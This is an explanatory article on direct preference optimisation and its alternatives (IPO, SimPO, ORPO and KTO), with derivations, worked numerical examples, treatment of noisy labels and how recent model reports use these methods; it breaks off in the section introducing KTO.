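# Alternatives to direct preference optimisation for aligning language models, and how they are compared

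## What is direct preference optimisation, and why look for alternatives?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people have marked one answer as better. Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer people preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way of fitting a language model to human preferences. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives. Most keep DPO's general plan and change one part: the form of the loss, the data required, or when the comparisons are collected. Each change addresses a weakness in a particular step of DPO's derivation.

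### From comparisons to a score

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. After the initial training on general text, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Someone has to write those examples, and they don't show the model what to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write a good one, which is the practical reason for learning from comparisons.

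A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. One data set in the 2023 paper contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two candidate replies and a label marking the one a human preferred. Another language model can also supply the label. The label records which answer was preferred, but not by how much.

To get from such labels to something a computer can maximise, RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score r(x,y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

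P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, by adjusting it until the labels in the data become as likely as possible under this formula. Then comes reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so as to maximise

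average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. It is the average, over the model's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could learn to give answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or to repeat a single high-scoring reply.

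### How DPO removes the reward model

The RLHF procedure involves several models at once and constant sampling of new answers. Rafailov and colleagues avoid both by solving the penalised objective on paper. Dividing it by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

average of [ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ].

Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm, which leaves the average of log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)] ). That is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets. The bracket falls short of being a probability distribution only because its values, summed over all answers, do not come to 1. Dividing it by that sum,

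Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β),

repairs the defect, at the cost of an extra term −log Z(x) that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best possible model is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, its odds against the other are e (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference model.

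As a recipe for building π* the formula is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. It can, however, be read backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer. The troublesome Z(x) is still there, but it has the same value for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between scores. In the subtraction it cancels. What remains is a formula for the chance that y_c beats y_r that contains no reward model, only the probabilities of two language models. Put the model in training, π, in the place of the unknown π*, ask for the parameters under which the labels are most likely, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

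L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β log[ π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ] ).

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function compatible with Bradley–Terry can be written in this form, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The shift changes neither the preferences nor the best model. Lambert shows in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that the loss takes four lines of code. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates halves peak memory.

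### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.04. (Real answers are hundreds of tokens long and have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on ratios.) Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are initially zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693.

After some updates, the chosen answer has probability 0.03 and the rejected one 0.02. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are log(0.03/0.02) = 0.405 and log(0.02/0.04) = −0.693. The gap is 1.099, σ of that is 0.75, and the loss has dropped to 0.288. With β = 0.1, the same probabilities give a gap of only 0.110 and a loss of 0.640, so moving further can still reduce the loss much more. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model.

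Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. The update is weighted by the probability that the implicit rewards still assign to the wrong ordering, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example with β = 1. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate into nonsense without this weight.

The loss would still be 0.288 even if the probability of the chosen answer had fallen to 0.01 and that of the rejected one to 0.0067, because DPO is a pairwise objective and depends only on the gap between them. Lambert shows a real training run of a small model in which this gap widens while the probability of the chosen answer drifts down.

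### The assumptions that the alternatives attack

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences can be reduced to scores. But a group of annotators can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists such cycles, and lasting differences in taste between annotators, among the ways real preferences violate the model.

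DPO also assumes that the KL penalty still constrains the model once it is built into the loss. Raheja and Pochhi note that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the model before it gets there. When every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows without limit, whatever the value of β. Identity preference optimisation was designed to fix this problem.

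DPO's requirements are another reason to look for alternatives. It needs a reference model, whose probabilities are a poor baseline for answers that the model would almost never give. It also needs two answers to the same prompt, whereas a thumbs-up button in a chat window rates only one.

Last, a fixed data set may not include the answers worth learning. If no pair contains a good answer to a certain kind of prompt, the loss does not directly favour one. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theoretical result that methods like DPO need data covering whatever the model might come to write, while reinforcement learning on newly generated answers needs data covering only what the best model would write.

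### Offline, iterative and online training

DPO in its original form is offline, meaning that all the preference pairs are collected before training begins. Ideally, developers sample both answers in each pair from the reference model and have annotators label them. In practice, developers prefer to reuse public data, in which the answers come from some other model. Even the summarisation experiment in the 2023 paper used human comparisons of summaries from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model.

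Iterative training gathers fresh pairs in a few large batches. Developers train the model, have it answer new prompts, obtain labels, and train again. Online training gathers new pairs from the current model throughout the run. People cannot label at that speed, so the annotator is nearly always a model. Mistral's report *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a typical set-up. For each prompt, the developers draw two answers from the current model, and a preference model reads both together and estimates the probability that each is better. They use that probability in the DPO loss instead of an all-or-nothing label.

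Answers are on-policy when they are sampled from the model being trained. Online pairs are always on-policy, while offline pairs are on-policy at most at the start of training, before the model has changed. Papers do not all use these terms the same way, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes iterative DPO as an online method. Fresh data do not fully solve the coverage problem. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference training midway between offline DPO and full reinforcement learning, and notes that it is still limited by what the model produces.

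### Win rates

Most claims that one of these methods beats another rest on a win rate, the share of prompts on which a model's answer is judged better than an opponent's. This figure depends on the opponent and the judge as well as the model. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and found that DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. When they compared the two methods directly, human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for concision and 47% when they did not, so the wording of the instructions changed which method won. GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, which is why later benchmarks try to correct for length.

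### DPO in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

Much post-training now relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem or a set of software tests. Developers who publish their training recipes disagree about whether to use DPO alongside RLVR, and at what stage.

The most informative measurements come from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their order is SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. For the reasoning model with 7 billion parameters they tried the stages in different combinations and averaged ten benchmarks:

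| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 |

These are single runs, so gaps of about a point should be treated with caution. A companion experiment gave a clearer result using chosen answers from a strong model (Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters) and rejected answers from a very weak one (0.6 billion), with no annotator. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. DPO was designed for learning from human preferences, but here it improved reasoning, and the contrast between chosen and rejected answers produced a gain that imitating the chosen answers did not.

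Other developers put DPO near the end of training and use fresh answers (online DPO). Mistral applies it to its instruction-following models straight after SFT, and to its reasoning models after SFT and then reinforcement learning. According to *Ministral 3*, online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version. It also helped reduce answers that never stop, because the developers automatically count any looping answer as the loser. In *Apertus 1.5*, the report on a Swiss public project, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) also apply DPO after RLVR, with online pairs for their 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture of offline and online pairs for their 70-billion-parameter model. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes online DPO as an extra alignment step, stopped early when the scores levelled off. *Limite 1B* (2026) still uses offline DPO,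 with one pass over some 18,000 pairs and a loss that averages over answer length, after the model has learned from a larger teacher.

Some teams don't use DPO. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that goes directly from SFT to RLVR. It argues that a learned reward model would only add noise, since a program can check the answer to every training prompt. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), treats this as common for reasoning and agent work. *Rufus-Air* (2026) aims to improve open-ended answers, which no program can check, but uses reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the training signal acts on the model's own answers. That is an objection to offline data more than to DPO's loss, and online DPO addresses it.

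These reports all cover models whose developers publish their methods. The companies with the strongest models disclose much less. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", since most laboratories have the engineers to run procedures that can produce better models. Lambert also thinks the choice among DPO's many variants matters far less than the base model and the data.

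## How does identity preference optimisation work?

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a variant of DPO that sets a finite target for the gap between the two answers in every preference pair. The developer chooses this target in advance. IPO's loss is lowest at the target and rises beyond it, whereas DPO's loss can keep falling as the gap widens. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derived IPO's loss by writing RLHF and DPO as special cases of one objective and changing one function in it.

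### One objective behind RLHF, DPO and IPO

The objective starts from the probability that one answer beats another, without assuming that answers have scores. Write p(y ≻ y′) for the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′, leaving the prompt out of the notation. Let μ be the sampling policy, the distribution that supplied the answers people compared. Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO) looks for the model π that maximises

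average of Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π and y′ from μ. The weight τ plays the part of β in DPO. Ψ can be any function that never decreases, and it determines how much a given rise in the probability of winning is worth.

The solution has the same form as the RLHF solution. If g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over opponents y′ drawn from μ, then π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(g(y)/τ).

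Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect which model is best. The objective is then equivalent to the RLHF objective, and DPO has the same optimum.

IPO sets Ψ to the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. Then g(y) is the average probability that y beats an answer from the sampling policy μ, written p(y ≻ μ). The model maximises its win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. Deriving this objective does not require the Bradley–Terry model.

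The log-odds and the identity function differ most when one answer is nearly certain to win. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, even though the second increase changes the outcome of fewer than one comparison in a hundred. Under the identity function, the same increases add 0.1 and 0.009.

### Why one-sided labels defeat the penalty

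If y always beats y′, the log-odds are infinite, and no finite penalty can outweigh them, so the best model under the DPO objective gives y′ a probability of zero, whatever the value of τ.

Small samples of labels are often unanimous even though people rarely are. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all agree about 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). With only one annotator, the data are always one-sided. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that some public data sets have a single label for each pair.

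Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this problem, even though it fits its reward model to the same labels, because the reward model underfits. A perfect fit to one-sided labels would need infinite scores, but regularisation keeps the scores finite. The KL penalty therefore still has an effect in the reinforcement learning stage. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

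When DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, that probability need not go to the chosen ones. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider data in which no answer appears in more than one pair, and a model that can set the probability of each answer freely. DPO's loss then approaches its minimum as the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero, provided each chosen answer keeps some probability, however small. Almost all the probability can therefore end up on answers that are not in the data. Changing β affects how fast training approaches this minimum, but not where it ends up. Real networks cannot set each probability separately, and developers usually stop training early, so the result describes a tendency of DPO more than a typical outcome.

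### From the objective to a loss

IPO could be run as reinforcement learning with p(y ≻ μ) as the reward, but that would bring back the reward model. Azar and colleagues avoid it with a derivation that begins like DPO's. For any two answers, define

h_π(y, y′) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′)/π_ref(y′) ).

This is the gap inside DPO's loss before multiplication by β. The formula for the best model implies that, for every pair of answers,

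h_π(y, y′) = ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ) / τ.

Finding the best model therefore means solving a large set of equations at once. The standard way to do this is to square the error in each equation and minimise the average over answers drawn from μ:

L(π) = average of [ h_π(y, y′) − ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) )/τ ]².

The win rates p(y ≻ μ) are unknown, so this loss cannot be computed. But the data contain a label I, which is 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues prove that replacing the unknown target with I/τ changes the loss only by a constant.

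The two targets differ for any particular pair, but on average they train the model in the same way. Let a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h_π(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′). Expanding the square gives a cross term, the average of h_π times the target, which is the only term that involves both the target and the model. With the label as target, a(y) is multiplied on average by p(y ≻ μ), and a(y′) by 1 − p(y′ ≻ μ). Since both answers come from μ, the total is the average of a(y) · (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1). The true win rates give the same expression, because an average answer from μ wins half its comparisons with other answers from μ.

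Each recorded pair counts twice, once in each order. With h short for h_π(y_c, y_r), the two terms are

½ [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + a constant.

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss for one pair:

L = ( h_π(y_c, y_r) − 1/(2τ) )².

Multiplying h by τ gives the difference in implicit reward between the two responses, and IPO's target for that difference is ½ for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this uniform target. Two responses that people can barely tell apart get the same target as a pair with an obvious winner, so IPO strengthens the training signal on close pairs and weakens it on clear ones. Several labels on the same pair reduce this effect, because contradictory labels pull the difference back towards zero.

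Azar and colleagues also prove that L(π) has only one minimum, the best model π*, provided μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same answers. The loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's logits, which are its scores before conversion to probabilities. It is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Without this condition, the loss can have infinitely many minimisers. For example, if there are three answers, the reference model is uniform, and μ picks only the first two, the loss fixes the ratio between those two probabilities but doesn't constrain the third. A real data set covers only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could write, so the theorem offers little assurance in practice. IPO is still a pairwise objective, and the probabilities of both answers in a pair can fall together, as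 they can under DPO.

### Two answers, worked through

Suppose there are only two answers, y₁ and y₂, and both the reference model and the sampling policy μ choose them equally often. If y₁ always beats y₂, its win rate against μ is ¾, because it ties with itself half the time and beats y₂ the other half. The win rate of y₂ is ¼. The difference is ½, so IPO gives y₁ a probability of σ(0.5/τ).

If 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, their win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, and IPO gives y₁ a probability of σ(0.3/τ). DPO gives y₁ a probability of σ(log 4/τ), because the log-odds of an 80% preference are log 4.

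| Probability of y₁ | τ = 10 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, y₁ always wins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IPO, y₁ always wins | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| DPO, y₁ wins 80% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.999999 |
| IPO, y₁ wins 80% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.953 |

When one response is preferred 80% of the time and there are enough labels to show this, τ controls DPO well. The same value of τ has different effects in DPO and IPO, so a fair comparison must tune it separately for each method.

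At τ = 1, DPO should give y₁ a probability of 0.80, but training on a single label moves it to 1, or to 0 if the annotator is in the minority. IPO should give y₁ a probability of 0.57, and a single label moves it to 0.62 or 0.38. Both methods treat the label as if every annotator agreed with it, but IPO limits how far it can move the model.

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems rather than language models. In these problems, a learner chooses among a few actions without a prompt. The model in the first two tests was three numbers, converted into probabilities for three actions. They trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

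In the first data set, action a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, once each. DPO raised the probability of a to 1 at every value of τ, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when τ was large. In the second test, which concerned an action that never wins, DPO drove that action's probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. Azar and colleagues consider this case much more common in real data, where many answers appear only once. However, the data set they print for it contains only two contradictory comparisons of a with b. Neither loss would change the probability of c on those data, so the printed list is probably missing a comparison.

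The third test used four actions, and the first three form a cycle. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. At τ = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth action and DPO the first, which the paper attributes to the lopsided 99%. DPO's choice is hard to reconcile with its loss. When every pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks actions by their average win probability, which is 0.69 for the fourth action and 0.50 for the first. Uneven sampling or incomplete training may explain the result.

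The first test confirms the algebra for one-sided labels. None of the tests shows whether the problem is serious in a network with billions of shared parameters, or whether fixing it produces better answers. Azar and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### What IPO's optimum depends on

As the penalty weight approaches infinity, the trained model should approach the reference model, and as the weight approaches zero, the model should always give the best answer. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO behaves this way only if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. IPO does not need this condition because its reward is a probability and so cannot be infinite.

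IPO and DPO share a proven limitation. Both move the model by an amount that depends on the preferences, not on how good the reference model already is. Suppose 80% of people prefer y₁ and the reference model already produces y₁ 80% of the time, so its odds are 4 to 1. At τ = 1, IPO multiplies these odds by e^0.3, which raises the probability to 84%. DPO multiplies them by 4, which raises it to 94%. The proof assumes one pair of answers for each prompt, Bradley–Terry preferences, and that at least one prompt the reference model handles well has the same preference probability as one it handles badly. The movement is useful to a developer who wants the highest win rate, but it is a fault if the aim is for answers to vary as human tastes do.

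IPO's optimum also depends on μ, since IPO maximises the win rate against answers sampled from μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed sampling policy, there are preferences for which IPO fails to rank the best answer first, even when that answer beats every other head to head.

For example, suppose answer A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. Under uniform sampling, the average win probability is 0.51 for A and 0.66 for B, so IPO favours B. If C makes up less than about 2% of the sampled answers, IPO favours A. A Bradley–Terry fit to uniformly sampled comparisons also ranks B first, so DPO is no better here.

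Chen and colleagues show that the problem disappears when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this condition. When it holds, IPO keeps the right order under any sampling policy, though sampling the better answers more often can still make the model favour them more strongly. The analysis assumes that the preference probabilities are known exactly.

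The same example shows how preferences can have a clear order and still not fit Bradley–Terry. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the misfit by adding the log-odds around a triangle of answers. For A against B, B against C and C against A, the sum is 0.04 + 4.60 − 0.04 = 4.60. Under Bradley–Terry it would be zero, because each log-odds would be a difference between two scores. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network cannot remove the resulting error in DPO. IPO's target, p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ), is always a difference between two scores, so a sufficiently flexible model can match it. However, the target records only each answer's average win rate against μ, not the results of individual match-ups. Wills and colleagues assume that no preference probability is exactly 0 or 1, which excludes the case IPO was designed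 for.

Missing comparisons also distort IPO. In an example from Fisch and colleagues, the first of three answers is labelled as better than the second, and the second as better than the third. IPO then separates the first and third by twice the target gap. Adding a label that the first beats the third shrinks the separation to 4/3 of the target gap, which is exactly what the ΨPO objective prescribes for a uniform μ. The larger separation is the error, and it arises because the data omit a pair that sampling from μ would have included. Fisch and colleagues instead count the shrinkage against IPO, because more evidence for the same ranking ought to increase confidence.

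### Noisy labels

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* recommends IPO for noisy data on the grounds that a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. The finite target gap does limit where the pair can end up, but it doesn't limit how strongly a wrong label pushes the model during training. The slope of DPO's loss with respect to the difference in implicit reward never exceeds 1, while the slope of IPO's squared loss grows with the distance from the target. If the model favours the right answer by 3 and the label is flipped, the slopes are 0.95 for DPO and 7 for IPO, although IPO should seldom let a gap grow that wide. Hu and colleagues also warn that a small τ, which makes the target 1/(2τ) very large, can destabilise training.

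Other methods keep DPO's logistic loss and correct it for an assumed error rate ε. Write ℓ(z) for the loss when the label is right and ℓ(−z) for the loss when it is reversed, where z is the difference in implicit reward. Conservative DPO (cDPO) minimises (1−ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z). With ε = 0.1 and one-sided labels, the minimum is at z = log 9 ≈ 2.2, so this small change also gives DPO a finite target. Robust DPO (rDPO) minimises

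[ (1−ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z) ] / (1−2ε),

whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. It requires a known error rate, and because it recovers DPO's original loss it also recovers the original problem with one-sided preferences. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes further methods that filter out uncertain pairs or detect wrong labels from how surprising the model finds each answer. *PLC-DPO* (2026) objects that most such methods never reverse a label, even when it is probably wrong.

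*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to know ε by using losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. Random flips then turn the average loss into (1−2ε)ℓ(z) + εK, which is minimised at the same point as the clean loss whenever ε is below ½. The logistic and squared losses lack this property. The guarantee covers only the order of the answers, and assumes that every pair of answers can occur in the data. It also assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on what the answers contain, though it may depend on which answer is truly better. An annotator who favours one model's style, the paper's own example of biased noise, is likely to break that last assumption.

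This kind of robustness also conflicts with IPO's purpose. If 20% of the labels on a pair disagree with the rest, it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the minority are mistakes or come from people with different tastes. A symmetric loss such as the sigmoid treats them as mistakes and widens the gap as much as it would with unanimous labels, whereas IPO keeps the gap smaller when labels disagree.

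Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove an error bound for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose hinge loss is zero once the gap is wide enough. If the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example form tight, well-separated clusters, the error on new pairs stays near zero until the share of flipped labels nears half. They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about traits such as a willingness to remove safety precautions, flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. With all three losses, accuracy stayed high at larger shares of flipped labels for the trait whose examples were better separated. The theory covers only short training, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value, so it does not apply to the later stage when DPO's gaps grow without limit. Accuracy here also means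 ranking two given answers correctly, and improving it does not necessarily improve the answers a model writes.

Fisch and colleagues evaluated the models' written answers, using training data with a systematic bias instead of random label flips. They relabelled pairs of forum-post summaries with a reward model that served as the ground truth, then built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80%. They compared DPO and IPO, each with its penalty weight tuned, against distillation, which trains a reward model on the biased pairs and uses its score differences as targets where IPO uses a constant. When the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, every version of distillation scored higher than both DPO and IPO on the ground-truth model. When it was preferred in more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model scored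 highest.

That fits Azar and colleagues' suggestion that an explicit reward model protects RLHF, and it shows that a finite target alone does not protect against biased labels. The most successful version at the low end combined several reward models trained on samples with different length biases, so its designers had to know which bias to expect. On helpfulness data without added bias, its advantage over DPO was small. A language-model judge preferred that version in 49.7% of comparisons and DPO in 46.9%.

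## Can training do without the reference model, the paired data or the separate fine-tuning stage?

IPO changes DPO's loss but still needs a reference model, two answers to every prompt and SFT beforehand. Three methods from 2024 relax these requirements. SimPO drops the reference model, ORPO drops both the reference model and the separate SFT stage, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad.

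### SimPO: no reference model

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. This is meant to make the training score match the probabilities the model uses when it writes. Under DPO, the chosen answer can have a higher implicit reward than the rejected one without being more likely. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained a model with DPO and found that the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

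With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π(y_r|x) − γ ).

The margin γ is added to the rejected answer's score, so the chosen answer has to lead by more than γ to come out ahead. The loss keeps falling as that lead grows, unlike IPO's loss, which is lowest when the lead equals its target.

Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens averaging −1.2. The summed log-probabilities are −200 and −120, so the rejected answer scores higher because it is shorter. To reverse that order, the model would have to raise the chosen answer's average above −0.6. The chosen answer's per-token average is already higher by 0.2. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.4 − 0.5) = 0.744. Without the margin γ it would be 0.513, so the margin strengthens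 the training signal on a pair that the model already ranks correctly.

Meng and colleagues tested the averaging and the margin on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. They reported a win rate adjusted for differences in answer length. For a model built on the base version of Mistral 7B, removing the averaging cut the win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model began to write long, repetitive answers. Removing the margin cut the win rate to 16.8%. On the instruction-tuned version, the margin made little difference (32.1% with it, 30.9% without).

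DPO can do without per-token averaging because the reference model's log-probability also falls with length, so subtracting it removes part of the effect. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that SimPO can be treated as if it had a uniform reference model. If a reference model gave every token the same probability, its average log-probability per token would be the same for all answers and would cancel out of the loss. Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, object that the optimum of DPO-type objectives shifts with the reference model, and so reflects a modelling choice as well as human preferences. Replacing the learned reference model with a uniform one, as SimPO in effect does, is also a modelling choice.

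Dropping the reference model saves a modest amount of computation. Compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO, SimPO reduced run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates the memory saved at 70–140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is the size of the reference model. But DPO can also avoid holding the reference model in memory if its probabilities are stored before training, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

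SimPO's main drawback is that it loses the KL penalty. Meng and colleagues found that small learning rates and varied data kept the model fairly close to its starting point, but they concede that training could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers degenerate. The margin also needs tuning. Raising it made the model rank held-out pairs more accurately, but the win rate rose and then fell, and the chosen answers became less likely on average.

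### ORPO: preferences and imitation in one stage

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) can train a model on preference pairs straight after pretraining. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed it to correct a weakness of supervised fine-tuning, whose loss does nothing to make rejected answers that resemble the chosen ones less likely. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen replies from a set of dialogues, the log-probability of the rejected replies rose too, and sometimes exceeded that of the chosen ones.

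ORPO adds a penalty to the SFT loss. Let P(y) be e raised to the average log-probability per token, and let odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)). The loss is

L = L_SFT(y_c) − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y_c)/odds(y_r) ] ).

For the two answers in the SimPO example, P is 0.368 and 0.301, so the odds are 0.582 and 0.431. The preference term is then 0.554, and the SFT term is 1.0 per token. With the λ of 0.1 that Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the total loss is 1.055. Most of this comes from the SFT term, so training mainly imitates the preferred answer and only weakly penalises the rejected one.

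ORPO uses odds rather than plain probabilities so that it penalises rejected answers only mildly. For the same two probabilities, the log-odds usually differ by more than the log-probabilities do, so a smaller change in the model satisfies the loss. ORPO's developers argue that with a plain probability ratio, the model would suppress the words of rejected answers too strongly while it is still learning the task. *RainbowPO* (2024) compares ORPO with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which also combines an SFT term with a reference-free preference term but uses summed log-probabilities instead of odds.

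ORPO needs two forward passes per batch instead of four, because only one model has to process each pair. It also made a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts from Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and measured how similar the answers to each prompt were, on a scale where 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after SFT and DPO. Answers to different prompts, however, were less alike after ORPO. The largest models Hong and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters.

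Gorbatovski and colleagues question the need for a single stage, and found that ORPO works better after a separate SFT stage. They point out that the preference term can be expanded, with p_c and p_r for the two values of P, into

−log p_c − log(1 − p_r) + log[ p_c(1 − p_r) + p_r(1 − p_c) ].

Within ORPO's loss, only the explicit SFT term stops the odds of the chosen and rejected responses from falling by the same factor. The first part of the preference term is also an SFT loss, but the last part offsets it. The preference term as a whole depends only on the ratio of the odds, so it doesn't change when both fall by the same factor.

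### KTO: one answer at a time

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only answers marked good or bad, as with a thumbs-up button. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size, by a factor of 2.25 for the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on monetary gambles.

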